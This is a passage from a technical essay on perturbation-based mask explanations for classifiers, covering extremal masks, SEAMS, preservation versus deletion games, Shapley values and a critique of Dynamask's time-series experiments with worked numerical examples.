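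They search for the best mask at areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and the extremal mask is the one with the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen threshold. In the three-feature example, the best mask gives an output of 3 with one feature, 4.0 with two and 4.2 with all three. The extremal mask therefore keeps one feature if the threshold is 70% of the original output, and two if it is 90%. We still have to choose the threshold, but unlike λ, it has a plain meaning.

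The meaning of "90% of the score" depends on where the scale starts. Fong and colleagues use the score before the network converts it into a probability. Adding the same constant to the scores of all classes changes none of the probabilities, but it changes which score counts as 90% of the original. They avoid the problem by requiring 100% of the original score. In the linear example, this threshold would keep every feature, however small its contribution. It gives small masks for pictures only because hiding the rest of a picture can push the score above its original value.

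### Smoothing without fading

Fixing the area does not rule out spurious patterns, so the masks still have to be smooth. Fong and colleagues build smoothness into the mask, so they need no smoothness penalty. The search adjusts a small auxiliary mask, and a fixed rule turns it into the smooth mask that the operator uses.

Ordinary blurring would be the obvious rule, but it makes everything fainter. Take the auxiliary mask 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and a kernel with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Ordinary blurring divides by the sum of the weights and gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The pixel that was fully kept is now half hidden. Max-convolution takes the largest weighted value instead of the average:

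m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Here m̄ is the auxiliary mask and k is the kernel. The example becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, so the kept pixel stays at 1 and the edges are still gradual. Fong and colleagues prove that a fully kept pixel always stays at 1 if the kernel is 1 at its centre, and that the finished mask never changes more steeply than the kernel does. Each fully kept point is therefore surrounded by a soft-edged disk, which is too large for fine patterns.

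A true maximum would pass the gradient only to the largest value, giving the search little information about the others. Fong and colleagues instead use a weighted average that strongly favours large values. The mask's soft edges conflict slightly with the area penalty, which pushes every mask value towards zero or one, so a smooth mask can satisfy the penalty closely but not perfectly.

### Does no smaller mask suffice?

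Fong and colleagues claim that any mask with a smaller area than the extremal mask gives a score below the threshold. If they are right, finding the extremal mask also shows that every smaller mask falls below the threshold, which makes the explanation far more informative than a single example of a mask that works.

The claim follows from their definition, but only for smooth masks. A smaller mask with a fine pattern might still reach the threshold, which is why they exclude such patterns. Even among smooth masks, the claim requires the search to find the best mask at each area and to try every area, and the procedure does neither.

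The areas form a coarse grid, so if the 10% mask fails and the 20% mask succeeds, the true minimum could be 11%. A finer grid would fix this but require more computation.

The search is the harder problem, because following the gradient leads only to a local optimum, where every small change increases the loss. Suppose a model responds only to a combination of two features, with output 4 · m₁ · m₂, and we minimise the loss (4 − 4m₁m₂)² + m₁ + m₂. If both mask values start at 0, the loss is 16. Raising either value alone leaves the output at 0 and increases the mask's area, m₁ + m₂, so the search does not move. If both values start at 0.5, the search finds a mask close to (1, 1), where the loss is about 2.

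Real searches do stop too early. Qi and colleagues minimised the 2017 objective with their own method, I-GOS, which replaces the ordinary gradient of the class score. At each step, they average the gradients at usually 20 points between the current mask and a mask that hides everything. The model's score is known to be low for the fully hidden picture, so this average points more directly towards a good solution. On masks of 28 by 28 values, I-GOS reached a lower total cost than the original search for all three pairs of weights that they compared:

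| Area weight | Smoothness weight | Cost with the 2017 search | Cost with I-GOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.335 | 0.224 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.486 | 0.374 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.679 | 0.610 |

Since both methods had the same objective, the 2017 search did not find the best masks. In a picture of an impala, for example, its mask ended up on the grass. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that I-GOS also gets stuck in some cases. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which describes I-GOS and its successor iGOS++, reports that direct optimisation suffers badly from local optima. These experiments concern the weighted objective, but the search for extremal masks follows gradients through the same kind of network and has no special safeguard against local optima.

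Fong and colleagues found that for 98.45% of the ImageNet pictures they tested, the score never fell as the mask's area grew, up to the extremal mask. This is reassuring, because a search that often failed badly would probably break this pattern. But the test is easy to pass on their standard grid of areas. If the extremal area is 20%, the test compares only the masks of 5% and 10%, and if it is 10%, there is nothing to compare. A set of masks could also pass if all of them were somewhat worse than the best possible.

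Running the model confirms that an extremal mask reaches the threshold, so its area is enough. But the search may have missed a smaller mask that also reaches it, so the area found is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

### SEAMS

Recent work has returned to reproducing the original output. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAMS, a method that minimises the squared error between the network's outputs for the original and perturbed pictures. The output can be a class probability or one of the network's internal representations of the picture. Using an internal representation lets a user look for the parts of the picture that preserve the network's overall description of a scene, not just one label.

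SEAMS controls the area with a budget α, which the search adjusts along with the mask. It starts with one unrestricted number per pixel, makes each positive, rescales them all so that their average is α, and cuts off anything above 1. If four pixels have the positive values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the budget is 0.25, the mask is (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05). Raising the first value to 18 changes the mask to (0.9, 0.05, 0.025, 0.025). Because the rescaling lowers the other pixels' values when one rises, most values end up close to 0 or 1 without any sorting.

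To prevent spurious masks, SEAMS fills the hidden parts with a mixture of a blurred copy of the picture and a distorted copy, which it rotates, swirls and recolours differently each time. It also crops, rotates and recolours the whole perturbed picture before the model receives it, much like a stronger form of the 2017 jitter.

However, the objective still adds 2 · α to the squared error, and Trędowicz and colleagues use the factor 2 for every model and output type. The squared error of a probability can't exceed 1, but the error of an internal description made of 384 numbers has no such limit. For a small vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches), the average budget over ten pictures was 1.7% for the class probability and 8.6% for the overall description. Part of this difference may be real, but part may come from the units, as in the three-feature example.

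Trędowicz and colleagues also repeated the search with five random seeds. For class probabilities on the same transformer, the area marked by both masks in a pair averaged 62% of the area marked by at least one. If the two masks are equally large, about a quarter of each is missing from the other, so a single run does not settle every pixel. Every run starts from the same uniform mask, so the differences presumably come from the random distortions. The overlap is still much higher than the 13% found for masks from two different networks.

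A longer search can also give a worse result. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the 10% of pixels that the mask ranked highest and filled in the rest, the class probability was 79.6% after 50 rounds of searching and 73.1% after 500. They explain that a longer search makes the mask smaller, so it ranks fewer pixels. The search objective rewards a small mask, but this test depends on how well the mask ranks a fixed number of pixels.

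### Where the search begins

The methods differ in where they start as well as in what they minimise:

| Method | What it rewards | Control of the area | Starting mask | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | Low score after deletion | Weighted penalty | Disk in the centre hidden | 300 |
| Qi and colleagues | Low score after deletion | Weighted penalty | Everything kept | 10–20 |
| Fong and colleagues | High score of the kept part | Fixed in advance | Everything kept | 1,600 for each area |
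| Trędowicz and colleagues | Same output as before | Budget with weighted penalty | 0.25 everywhere | 2,000 |

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, study the starting point for a different kind of search. They divide a picture into about 64 regions and either keep or hide each one. A greedy search begins with the region that scores highest alone, then keeps adding whichever region raises the score most. Suppose region A alone scores 0.5, B and C score 0.1 each, and B and C together score 0.9. The greedy search takes A first, and if adding B or C to it gives only 0.55, it never finds the best pair.

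TRACE draws many random masks with a fixed number of regions. It keeps the masks with the highest scores, makes their regions more likely in the next draw, and repeats. The best mask can serve as the explanation or as the start of a greedy ranking. For one image classifier, starting from a TRACE mask improved the ranking's average score from 0.843 to 0.868 with fewer runs of the model, so the plain greedy search had missed better combinations. Another way to choose the start is to try pairs of larger regions. This helped in most tests but slightly worsened some rankings for another classifier.

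Gu and colleagues say that TRACE returns the best mask it has seen, "not a certified global optimum". There are about 150 billion ways to choose 10 regions out of 64, which is too many to check. But there are only 41,664 ways to choose 3, so one could test them all and establish whether any set of three regions reaches the threshold. This would take roughly ten times as many model runs as Gu and colleagues needed for one greedy ranking.

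## What does a mask value mean, and what does it leave out?

The influence of the objective on a mask is easiest to see in small models, where we can work out every mask by hand.

### Either reading, or both together

Suppose a hospital alarm outputs 1 when a patient's heart rate or lactate is high, and 0 otherwise, and that both are high for this patient. Hiding a reading replaces it with a normal one. In the preservation game, the smallest mask that keeps the alarm on keeps only one of the high readings, and keeping either one satisfies the objective equally well. In the deletion game, the mask has to hide both readings to turn the alarm off, because either one alone is enough to trigger it.

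If the alarm requires both readings to be high, the results swap. Preservation has to keep both, and deletion can hide either one.

| Alarm rule | Preservation keeps | Deletion hides | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate OR lactate | Either one | Both | ½ and ½ |
| Heart rate AND lactate | Both | Either one | ½ and ½ |

Preservation finds what Fong and Vedaldi call "a minimal subset of sufficient evidence", while deletion finds necessary evidence. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set of features as sufficient if it preserves the model's output, and as necessary if removing it makes the output uninformative.

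These definitions concern sets of features, so a deletion mask can include a feature that the prediction could do without and omit one that it needs. Under the OR rule, deletion marks both readings, although either one alone is enough to trigger the alarm. Under the AND rule, the alarm needs both readings, but deletion marks only one because hiding one is enough to stop the alarm.

One could instead ask for a set that is both sufficient and necessary. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls such a set a complete explanation if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient and necessary. For the alarm, the complete explanation is both readings whether the rule is OR or AND, so it doesn't show whether one reading would have been enough. We need the results of both games to tell the two rules apart.

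*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which explains time-series classifiers, expresses these ideas as probabilities. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that the marked part alone preserves the predicted class, given that the unmarked part alone does not. If we mark only the heart rate under the OR rule, the unmarked lactate always preserves the alarm, so the condition never holds and the probability is undefined, even though the heart rate alone is sufficient. The paper's joint probability, that the marked part preserves the class and the unmarked part does not, is 0 when we mark only the heart rate and 1 when we mark both heart rate and lactate.

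With a trained network, the two games can also disagree because one of the searches works badly. In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) compared the two games on artificial three-variable series like those of Crabbé and van der Schaar. Precision, the share of marked entries that truly matter, was 0.885 for preservation and 0.346 for deletion, averaged over all cut-offs for counting an entry as marked. Marking every entry would give 0.333, since a third of them matter. Deletion found more of the relevant entries, with an average recall of 0.863 against 0.781, but only by marking far too many entries. Enguehard suspects that the deletion objective is the problem. He saw no clear answer to how far deletion should move the output, so he aimed for the model's output on an input of zeros.

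### Shapley values

The table's last column comes from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. To apply them to a prediction, we start with every feature hidden and restore the features one at a time, noting how much each one changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output over all possible orders.

The first reading added raises the output from 0 to 1 under the OR rule, and the second does so under the AND rule. Each reading is first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so both receive ½ under either rule. Sarpong and Commey give the properties that force this result: interchangeable features receive equal values, and the values add up to the difference between the full output and the output with everything hidden. A preservation mask for the OR alarm isn't guaranteed to have either property,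 and it can give one reading 1 and the other 0 even though the two are interchangeable.

Covert and colleagues restate the mask objectives in terms of the same theory. In effect, every feature carries the same penalty λ, and the preservation search picks the group whose output exceeds its total penalty by the most. With a penalty of 0.1, keeping one reading under the OR rule scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and keeping both scores 0.8, so the search keeps one. Under the AND rule, keeping both still scores 0.8 but keeping one scores −0.1, so it keeps both.

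Covert and colleagues consider Shapley values the most complete summary of how a model depends on its features, and they call selections such as masks coarse. But they also see a case for simplicity, citing a user study in which people were less likely to understand displays of Shapley values than simpler explanations. Computing exact Shapley values also requires the model's output for every subset of features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so larger inputs need estimates from a sample of the orders in which features can be added.

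In the alarm example, a preservation mask and a deletion mask together distinguish OR from AND, but the Shapley values are the same for both rules. The Shapley values are therefore not more complete than the masks, at least in this case.

### How often is there more than one answer?

The OR alarm has two equally good preservation masks, and image classifiers often behave similarly. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) defines a minimal sufficient explanation as a smallest region that keeps at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when the rest of the picture is blurred or set to zero. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports a search for such regions in 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each divided into 7 by 7 patches. About 30% of the pictures had more than one explanation, even when any two could share at most one patch. The search follows only the most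 promising combinations of patches, so it can miss explanations, and the true share may be higher.

When two runs of a mask search give different results, the search may have failed, or either region may be enough to preserve the prediction. Running the model on the input under each mask helps to tell these cases apart. If the model's score reaches the threshold with each mask and the masks overlap little, both are correct answers to the preservation game.

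Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, argue that showing only one explanation severely limits insight into a classifier. Their program, MULTEX, computes several for each picture, which is especially useful for finding errors. If the only mask shown highlights a dog's face, a reader could miss that the classifier might give the same label from a patch of grass alone.

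A mask is sufficient if the masked picture produces the prediction by itself, but the model may also use evidence outside the mask. On some lung and brain scans, the masks in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) left out regions that other attribution methods highlighted, and the paper concedes that it is hard to say whether those regions contributed to the prediction.

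### When contributions cancel

Restoring a high reading never turns the alarm's output off. In many models, though, some evidence lowers the output, which creates a new problem for masks. In an invented linear risk score, a patient's lactate contributes +4, a healthy blood pressure −4 and a fast heart rate +2. The score is 2, and it would be 0 with all three readings hidden.

To reproduce this score with a small mask, we minimise

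(2 − 4m₁ + 4m₂ − 2m₃)² + m₁ + m₂ + m₃

where m₁ belongs to lactate, m₂ to blood pressure and m₃ to heart rate. Here λ is 1. To raise the score with the same penalty, we minimise

m₁ + m₂ + m₃ − (4m₁ − 4m₂ + 2m₃)

| Method | Lactate | Blood pressure | Heart rate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the score | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 1.88 |
| Raise the score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Reproduce it, values 0 or 1 only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
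| Shapley values | +4 | −4 | +2 | Sum: 2 |

The mask that reproduces the score uses lactate because lactate adds 4 points per unit of mask, twice as many as heart rate. Showing half of the lactate would give exactly 2, but the penalty makes the search stop slightly lower, at 0.47. Showing blood pressure would lower the output and increase the penalty, so its mask value stays at 0. Reducing λ doesn't bring the lactate value close to 1, because the value approaches 0.5 as λ approaches zero.

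Hiding blood pressure alone would raise the score from 2 to 6, and hiding heart rate alone would reduce it to 0, yet a reader of this mask would probably conclude that both were irrelevant and that lactate was moderately important. Lactate's mask value is low because its contribution is larger than the whole score, so half of it is enough to reproduce the score.

When the objective rewards a higher score, lactate and heart rate get 1 because each contributes more than λ, and blood pressure gets 0. This mask correctly identifies the readings that push the risk up. But together they give 6, and a reader could easily think that they account for the actual score of 2. Lactate also contributes twice as much as heart rate, though both get 1. Blood pressure gets the same 0 as a reading that the model ignores.

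If the mask may contain only zeros and ones, the one that best reproduces the score keeps only heart rate, which gives exactly 2. The three masks thus highlight lactate alone, lactate with heart rate, and heart rate alone. Each is optimal for its objective and set of allowed values. Only the Shapley values, which equal the contributions in a linear model, show that two large effects cancelled.

### What does 0.5 mean?

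A mask value of 0.5 means an equal mix of the original input and its replacement, not that the input is half as important. Consider an alarm that sounds when the heart rate exceeds 100, with 80 as the replacement value. For a patient at 120, the alarm stays on as long as the mask value is above 0.5. For a patient at 160, it stays on as long as the mask value is above 0.25. The search for a small mask therefore gives the more extreme heart rate the lower mask value.

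An intermediate value can also be a by-product of the search. Suppose the OR alarm responds to partly hidden readings with m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, which matches the rule when both values are 0 or 1. We want to reproduce the output of 1, with λ = 0.1. If both values start at 0.5, they receive the same gradient in every round, so they rise together and stop at 0.63. Yet the best masks are (0.95, 0) and (0, 0.95), whose total loss is 0.098 rather than 0.145. If the two values differed even slightly, the search would move towards one of these masks. The 0.63 comes from the model's symmetry and the equal starting values, not from how strongly the alarm depends on either reading.

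Covert and colleagues see the values between 0 and 1 only as a way to make the search practical. If so, the values need no meaning as long as the final mask is close to zeros and ones. When it isn't, one can round. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) keeps a feature if its mask value is above 0.5 and drops it otherwise. This cut-off would drop every feature in the risk-score mask (0.47, 0, 0) and give an output of 0. One should therefore run the model again after rounding a mask.

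Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest ranking features by starting with a small mask area and increasing it, so that features appear in order of importance. This works only if features that enter the mask stay in it. In the risk score, heart rate is the best single reading to keep for reproducing the output. The best two are lactate and blood pressure, which reproduce the score exactly, while either other pair misses it by 4. Heart rate therefore appears first and then drops out when the area grows to two readings.

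### The probability reading

Crabbé and van der Schaar go further and call it natural to interpret a mask value as the probability that the feature is salient, meaning important for the prediction. They use this to define two measures for any group A of features. The first is mask information:

I(A) = −Σ ln(1 − m)

In information theory, an outcome with probability p carries −ln p of information, so rarer outcomes carry more. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace p with 1 − m so that the measure grows with the mask value m. If the mask values were independent probabilities, I(A) would measure how surprising it would be if no feature in group A mattered.

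The other measure, mask entropy, is lowest when every value is 0 or 1 and highest when every value is 0.5:

S(A) = −Σ [m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m)]

One example compares two groups of ten features. The first has three values of 0.9 and seven of 0, and the second has ten values of 0.5. Both have information of about 6.9, because 0.1³ and 0.5¹⁰ are both about 0.001. The entropy is 0.98 for the first group and 6.93 for the second, which matches the impression that three clear marks are easier to read than ten vague ones.

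The entropy is a sensible measure of a mask's legibility. Interpreting mask values as probabilities is harder to defend, and Crabbé and van der Schaar themselves call them "pseudo-probabilities". They warn that the mask entropy is not the Shannon entropy of the data, and that there is no reason to treat the features as independent, as the sums do.

The search that produces a mask doesn't justify reading its values as probabilities. If 0.9 were a probability, about nine in ten features with that value would matter, but the objective doesn't reward such a match. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's procedure, the weight of the area penalty typically grows a thousandfold during the search, from 0.1 to 100, which they say pulls the values towards 0 and 1. The low entropy of the finished mask therefore comes largely from this penalty and doesn't show certainty about which features matter.

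A blending value and a probability of keeping a feature are different quantities, with different best values even in a linear model. In the risk score example, suppose we show the lactate reading with probability 0.47, its mask value, and hide the other two readings. The output is then either 4 or 0, which is always off by 2 from the true score of 2. Blending in 47% of the reading gives 1.88, which is nearly right. If we instead minimised the average objective over such random choices, the best mask would always show heart rate and never show the other two.

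Mask information also has the practical defect of being infinite when any value in the group is exactly 1, which the search permits. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest keeping all values strictly below 1, but the result then depends on the limit chosen. A fully marked feature contributes 4.6 if the limit is 0.99 and 9.2 if it is 0.9999.

This makes comparisons between methods difficult. In one test, the model used only 5 of 50 variables, and Crabbé and van der Schaar calculated both measures over the entries that mattered. Their masks had an information of 252 and an entropy of 0.7, while four other methods had an information of 8 to 13 and an entropy of 11.0 to 12.6. But those methods don't produce masks, so Crabbé and van der Schaar rescaled each method's scores to run from 0 to 1. Scores of 10, 1, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so one large score makes all the others look weak. The other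 methods also lack a penalty that pushes values toward 0 or 1. The differences show that the masks are sharper, which is useful, but not that they capture more of what the model uses.

Covert and colleagues show that an information reading is sound only when the model's output is averaged over plausible values of the hidden features, given the ones that remain. The cross-entropy between the original output and this average measures, up to a constant, how much the prediction changes when the model has only the kept features. This quantity depends on the model's output, whereas mask information depends only on the mask and would be the same for any model whose mask had the same values.

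### The missing sign

A mask value between 0 and 1 can't show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. Enguehard acknowledges this and says that solving it would be very useful in healthcare. In his study of hospital mortality, the masks marked bicarbonate level and systolic blood pressure among the most important variables for patients the model predicted would die, but they can't show whether a given patient's blood pressure raised the predicted risk or partly offset other signs of danger.

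His claim that the problem is inherent to perturbation-based methods such as his is too broad. Occlusion gives signed values, because covering a region can raise or lower the score. The sign is lost when a search summarises many such changes in one non-negative number per feature. Deletion has the same problem if it rewards any large change in the output, as Crabbé and van der Schaar's version does. In the risk score, hiding lactate changes the output from 2 to −2, and hiding blood pressure changes it from 2 to 6. Both change the output by 4, so a mask limited to one reading could mark either equally well.

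*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tries to separate different kinds of response by comparing two versions of an input, such as a picture with its original background and the same picture with another one. The method reveals both versions gradually from the same uninformative starting point and records the difference between their scores at each stage. If the final difference is substantial, differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, all earlier differences count as fragility. The three amounts add up to the average size of the difference.

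This split picks up something that size alone misses. In one set of You's experiments, models were trained on coloured shapes so that the effect of an object's colour stayed the same, disappeared or reversed when the wall behind it changed. Across 30 models, contradiction correlated at 0.96 with how often the labels swapped, while the total size of the response correlated at −0.04.

However, contradiction here means opposition to the final effect of the same change, not evidence against the prediction. Suppose we apply DECAF to the risk score by comparing the full record with one where blood pressure is hidden, and reveal both by blending. The difference goes steadily from 0 to −4. It always has the same sign as the final difference, so all of it counts as evidence, with an average size of 2. For lactate, the difference goes from 0 to +4, which again gives 2 units of evidence and no contradiction.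 The two readings have identical profiles even though their effects are opposite. DECAF does calculate the sign of the final difference, which distinguishes them, but we can also get that sign by hiding each reading once. DECAF also needs someone to choose which change to study, whereas a mask search chooses among all the features.

A simpler remedy is to run two searches. One looks for a small set of features that raises the score when kept, and the other for a small set that raises it when hidden. Suppose the risk score had a fourth reading, which the model ignores. With λ = 1, the search that penalises keeping gives (1, 0, 1, 0), and the search that penalises hiding gives (1, 0, 1, 1). Lactate and heart rate have 1 in both masks and support a high score. Blood pressure has 0 in both and opposes it. The ignored reading has 0 when keeping is penalised and 1 when hiding is penalised.

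This separation is exact only for a linear model whose contributions are larger than the penalty. In a network, a feature may raise the score when combined with some features and lower it when combined with others, as the object's colour did in some of You's models. Each mask then shows only whether the feature raises or lowers the score in combination with the other features that mask keeps.

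## How does the idea carry over from images to time series?

Most of the method works on time series unchanged, including the mask, the blending step and the fixed model. Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, takes the area penalty and the extremal mask from the 2019 work on images, and differs mainly in how it treats time.

The order of pixels in an image matters along both axes, but in a table of hospital readings only the order in time matters. Hour 12 has to come between hours 11 and 13, whereas the lactate column could go anywhere in the table. A reading's significance also often depends on the readings just before and after it.

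### One decision, three prices

Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with an invented model that trades a security. It recommends selling just after the price has peaked, buying just after it has bottomed out, and waiting otherwise. A decision to buy or sell needs three consecutive prices, because identifying a peak or a low means comparing a price with the ones before and after it.

Suppose that the prices on four days are 98, 100, 103 and 101. On the fourth day the model recommends selling, because 103 is higher than the price on either side. The effect of hiding the 103 depends on what replaces it:

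| Replacement for the third price | Last three prices | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average of 95 | 100, 95, 101 | Buy |
| Average of that day and the day before | 100, 101.5, 101 | Sell |
| Average of the two neighbouring days | 100, 100.5, 101 | Wait |

The long-run average turns the peak into a trough, so the model gives the opposite advice. Only the average of the two neighbours removes the peak without creating a trough.

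Replacing a price with a constant ignores the level of the neighbouring prices, but the model still receives the prices in order, which is why the replacement makes it output "buy". Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore go too far when they object that general-purpose methods such as Shapley values ignore the order of time because they treat every time step as a separate feature.

Using neighbouring prices as replacements doesn't ensure that the mask marks all three prices. Suppose we replace every hidden price with the average of that day and the day before. If we keep only the 103, the last three prices become 99, 103 and 102, and the model still predicts "sell". If we keep only the fourth day's price, they become 99, 101.5 and 101, and the prediction is again "sell". Two different preservation masks therefore tie for smallest, each marking one day. A reader who sees a mark on the 103 has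 to look at the days around it to recognise a peak.

### Many inputs, many outputs

The main difficulty with time series is reading the mask. Most people can recognise a spoon in the marked part of a photograph at a glance, but they have to read marks scattered over 31 variables and 48 hours one by one. Small masks with clear values therefore have an additional advantage here. Crabbé and van der Schaar also name the large number of inputs as a difficulty, but the mortality model has only 1,488 inputs, compared with 50,176 pixels in a picture.

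The output may be a series too. The mortality model gives one probability after 48 hours, but the trading model gives a recommendation every day. Dynamask handles both by adding up the error over all output times t. For a model that predicts quantities, the error is

L_e(M) = Σ_t Σ_i (f(perturbed X)(t, i) − f(X)(t, i))²

where i runs over the predicted quantities. For a model that predicts class probabilities, it is the cross-entropy

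L_e(M) = −Σ_t Σ_c f(X)(t, c) · log f(perturbed X)(t, c)

where c runs over the classes.

Because of the sum over t, one mask explains the whole output series. For the trading model, the mask could mark a dozen prices without showing which recommendation each supports. To explain one recommendation, we would keep only its term in the sum and search for a separate mask.

### Dynamask's objective

For a chosen area a, Dynamask looks for the mask that minimises

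L_e(M) + λ_a · L_a(M) + λ_c · L_c(M)

The second term, L_a, is the sorted-list penalty of Fong and colleagues, which holds the mask to the area a. The third term penalises jumps between successive mask values of the same variable:

L_c(M) = Σ_t Σ_i |m(t + 1, i) − m(t, i)|

Marking heart rate from hour 10 to hour 15 adds 2 to the penalty, because the mask value jumps once at each end. Marking six separate hours in the middle of the record adds 12. The penalty doesn't include differences between variables, because the order of the columns is arbitrary.

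This penalty adds up absolute differences, whereas the one that Fong and Vedaldi used for pictures cubes each difference and so favours gradual edges. Here, a rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total whether it takes one hour or four. The penalty therefore favours masks that change rarely, but it does not favour gradual changes over sudden ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar present it as optional, for users who expect importance to change slowly or who prefer masks that are easier to read. It would be a poor choice for a model that reacts to isolated spikes.

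The search for an extremal mask works as it does for pictures, except that the threshold ε applies to the error instead of the score:

a* = min {a : L_e(M_a) < ε}

Here M_a is the best mask of area a. Cross-entropy makes the threshold ε harder to set, because the error is not zero even when the mask reproduces the output perfectly. If the original probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the lowest possible error is 0.67. In one experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar set ε to 90% of the error of a mask that keeps everything. For this output, ε would be 0.61, which no mask can reach. The 90% is presumably a mistake, since a usable threshold has to be above the error of the full input.

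### A function with known inputs

The first of their three experiments in 2021 used a function whose relevant inputs they had chosen. Each record had 50 variables over 50 time steps, and each value depended weakly on the three before it. The function added up the squares of the relevant variables at the relevant time steps and returned 0 at all others. One version had 5 relevant variables over 25 time steps, and the other had 25 over 5. In both versions, 125 of the 2,500 inputs (5%) were relevant.

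Crabbé and van der Schaar compared Dynamask with four methods:

- occlusion
- permutation, which swaps a feature's values between records
- integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input
- Shapley values estimated from a sample of orders

Precision and recall are averages over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, with the other methods' scores rescaled to that range. Precision was 0.99 or 1.00 for every method. Dynamask's recall was 0.58 when few variables were relevant and 0.68 when few time steps were relevant, while no other method exceeded 0.16.

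They concluded that Dynamask identifies far more of the relevant inputs, but the recall score doesn't support this. The score is averaged over all cut-offs, and an input with a mask value of 0.7 counts as marked at every cut-off up to 0.7, or 70% of them. Recall is therefore the mean mask value of the relevant inputs. Dynamask's values were nearly all 0 or 1, so it marked roughly 58% of those inputs in the first version.

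A rival method could have far lower recall even if it found every relevant input. The function adds up squares, so replacing a relevant input x with zero changes the output by exactly x². Occlusion with zeros would therefore give each relevant input the score x² and each irrelevant one 0, and the inputs with non-zero scores would be exactly the relevant ones. But after rescaling, the largest score becomes 1 and most others become small. For 125 values from a normal distribution, the mean rescaled score would be about 0.13, close to the 0.14 that occlusion got. The rivals' low recall is thus what we would expect from scores that measure every contribution correctly.

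The range of areas also helped Dynamask. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried 50 areas from 0.1% to 5% and kept the mask with the lowest error. They stopped at 5% because the error levelled off there, and a user could find that point without knowing the answer. But 5% is exactly the true share, so the search could hardly mark too much.

Each output of this function also depends only on values from the same time step, so the test can't show whether Dynamask handles cases that need context, such as the three-price decision.

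### A hidden state

The second experiment added a trained network. Crabbé and van der Schaar generated 1,000 series with three variables and 200 time steps from a two-state hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state switches at random and determines how the data look. The probability of the label at each time step was set by the second variable in the first state and by the third variable in the second state. They trained a recurrent network on 800 series to predict the labels and searched for masks on the other 200. They counted one variable per time step, a third of the inputs, as relevant.

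| Method | Precision | Recall | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.45 | At most 0.85 | At most 0.70 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.60 | At most 0.85 | At most 0.70 |

Tonekaboni and colleagues developed FIT and designed the original version of this test. The last two columns, AUROC and AUPRC, depend only on how a method ranks the inputs. AUROC is the chance that a relevant input ranks above an irrelevant one, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Dynamask's lead over integrated gradients was much smaller on these fairer measures than on precision, and a later corrected rerun changed the ranking of the methods.

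With a cut-off of 0.5, Dynamask marked 32% of the inputs and integrated gradients 87%. Crabbé and van der Schaar take this as evidence that Dynamask selects no more than necessary. But they searched only mask areas from 15% to 35%, so a mask of about the right size was almost guaranteed.

The assumed ground truth is also questionable, because it lists the inputs that determine the labels, which may not be the inputs the network uses. Which variable matters depends on the state, and the network has to infer the state from the data. The averages of the second and third variables each differ by 2 between the states, which is more than two standard deviations, so a network can use both variables to recognise the state even though only one of them sets the label.

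The printed switching probabilities are also a problem. From either state, the chance of being in the first state at the next step is 10%, and the chance of being in the second is 90%. If the data followed these probabilities, the third variable would be the relevant one at about 90% of time steps. Marking it at every step, without looking at the network, would then give a precision and a recall of about 0.90, both higher than Dynamask's. Either the printed numbers contain a mistake or the test is much easier than it looks.

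This is the only one of the three experiments in which Crabbé and van der Schaar used the jump penalty. That penalty would favour the constant mask, which never jumps. They don't compare masks with and without the penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it helped.

### Intensive-care mortality

The third experiment used the mortality model. Nobody knows which readings this model depends on, so Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how much the prediction changed when they replaced the selected readings with the patient's own average. They used the deletion version of Dynamask, which selects 149 readings at an area of 10%. Over a range of areas, replacing Dynamask's selections changed the prediction most, although the predicted outcome rarely changed between death and survival.

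The original paper shows these results as curves, but Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) give figures in *CGS-Mask* from their own comparison on the same hospital data. When they replaced the top 10% of readings, the cross-entropy was 0.072 for Dynamask, 0.051 for integrated gradients and between 0.031 and 0.035 for the remaining older methods. These figures correspond to a typical probability of about 93%, 95% and 97% for the model's original prediction. Dynamask therefore had the greatest effect of these methods, but the model usually still gave its original prediction a high probability.

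Dynamask has a built-in advantage in this test, which replaced readings with the patient's own mean and measured the change in the prediction. Its search had already selected readings to maximise that change, using what was in effect the same replacement value. The result shows that the search works, but not that the same readings would matter most under a different replacement.

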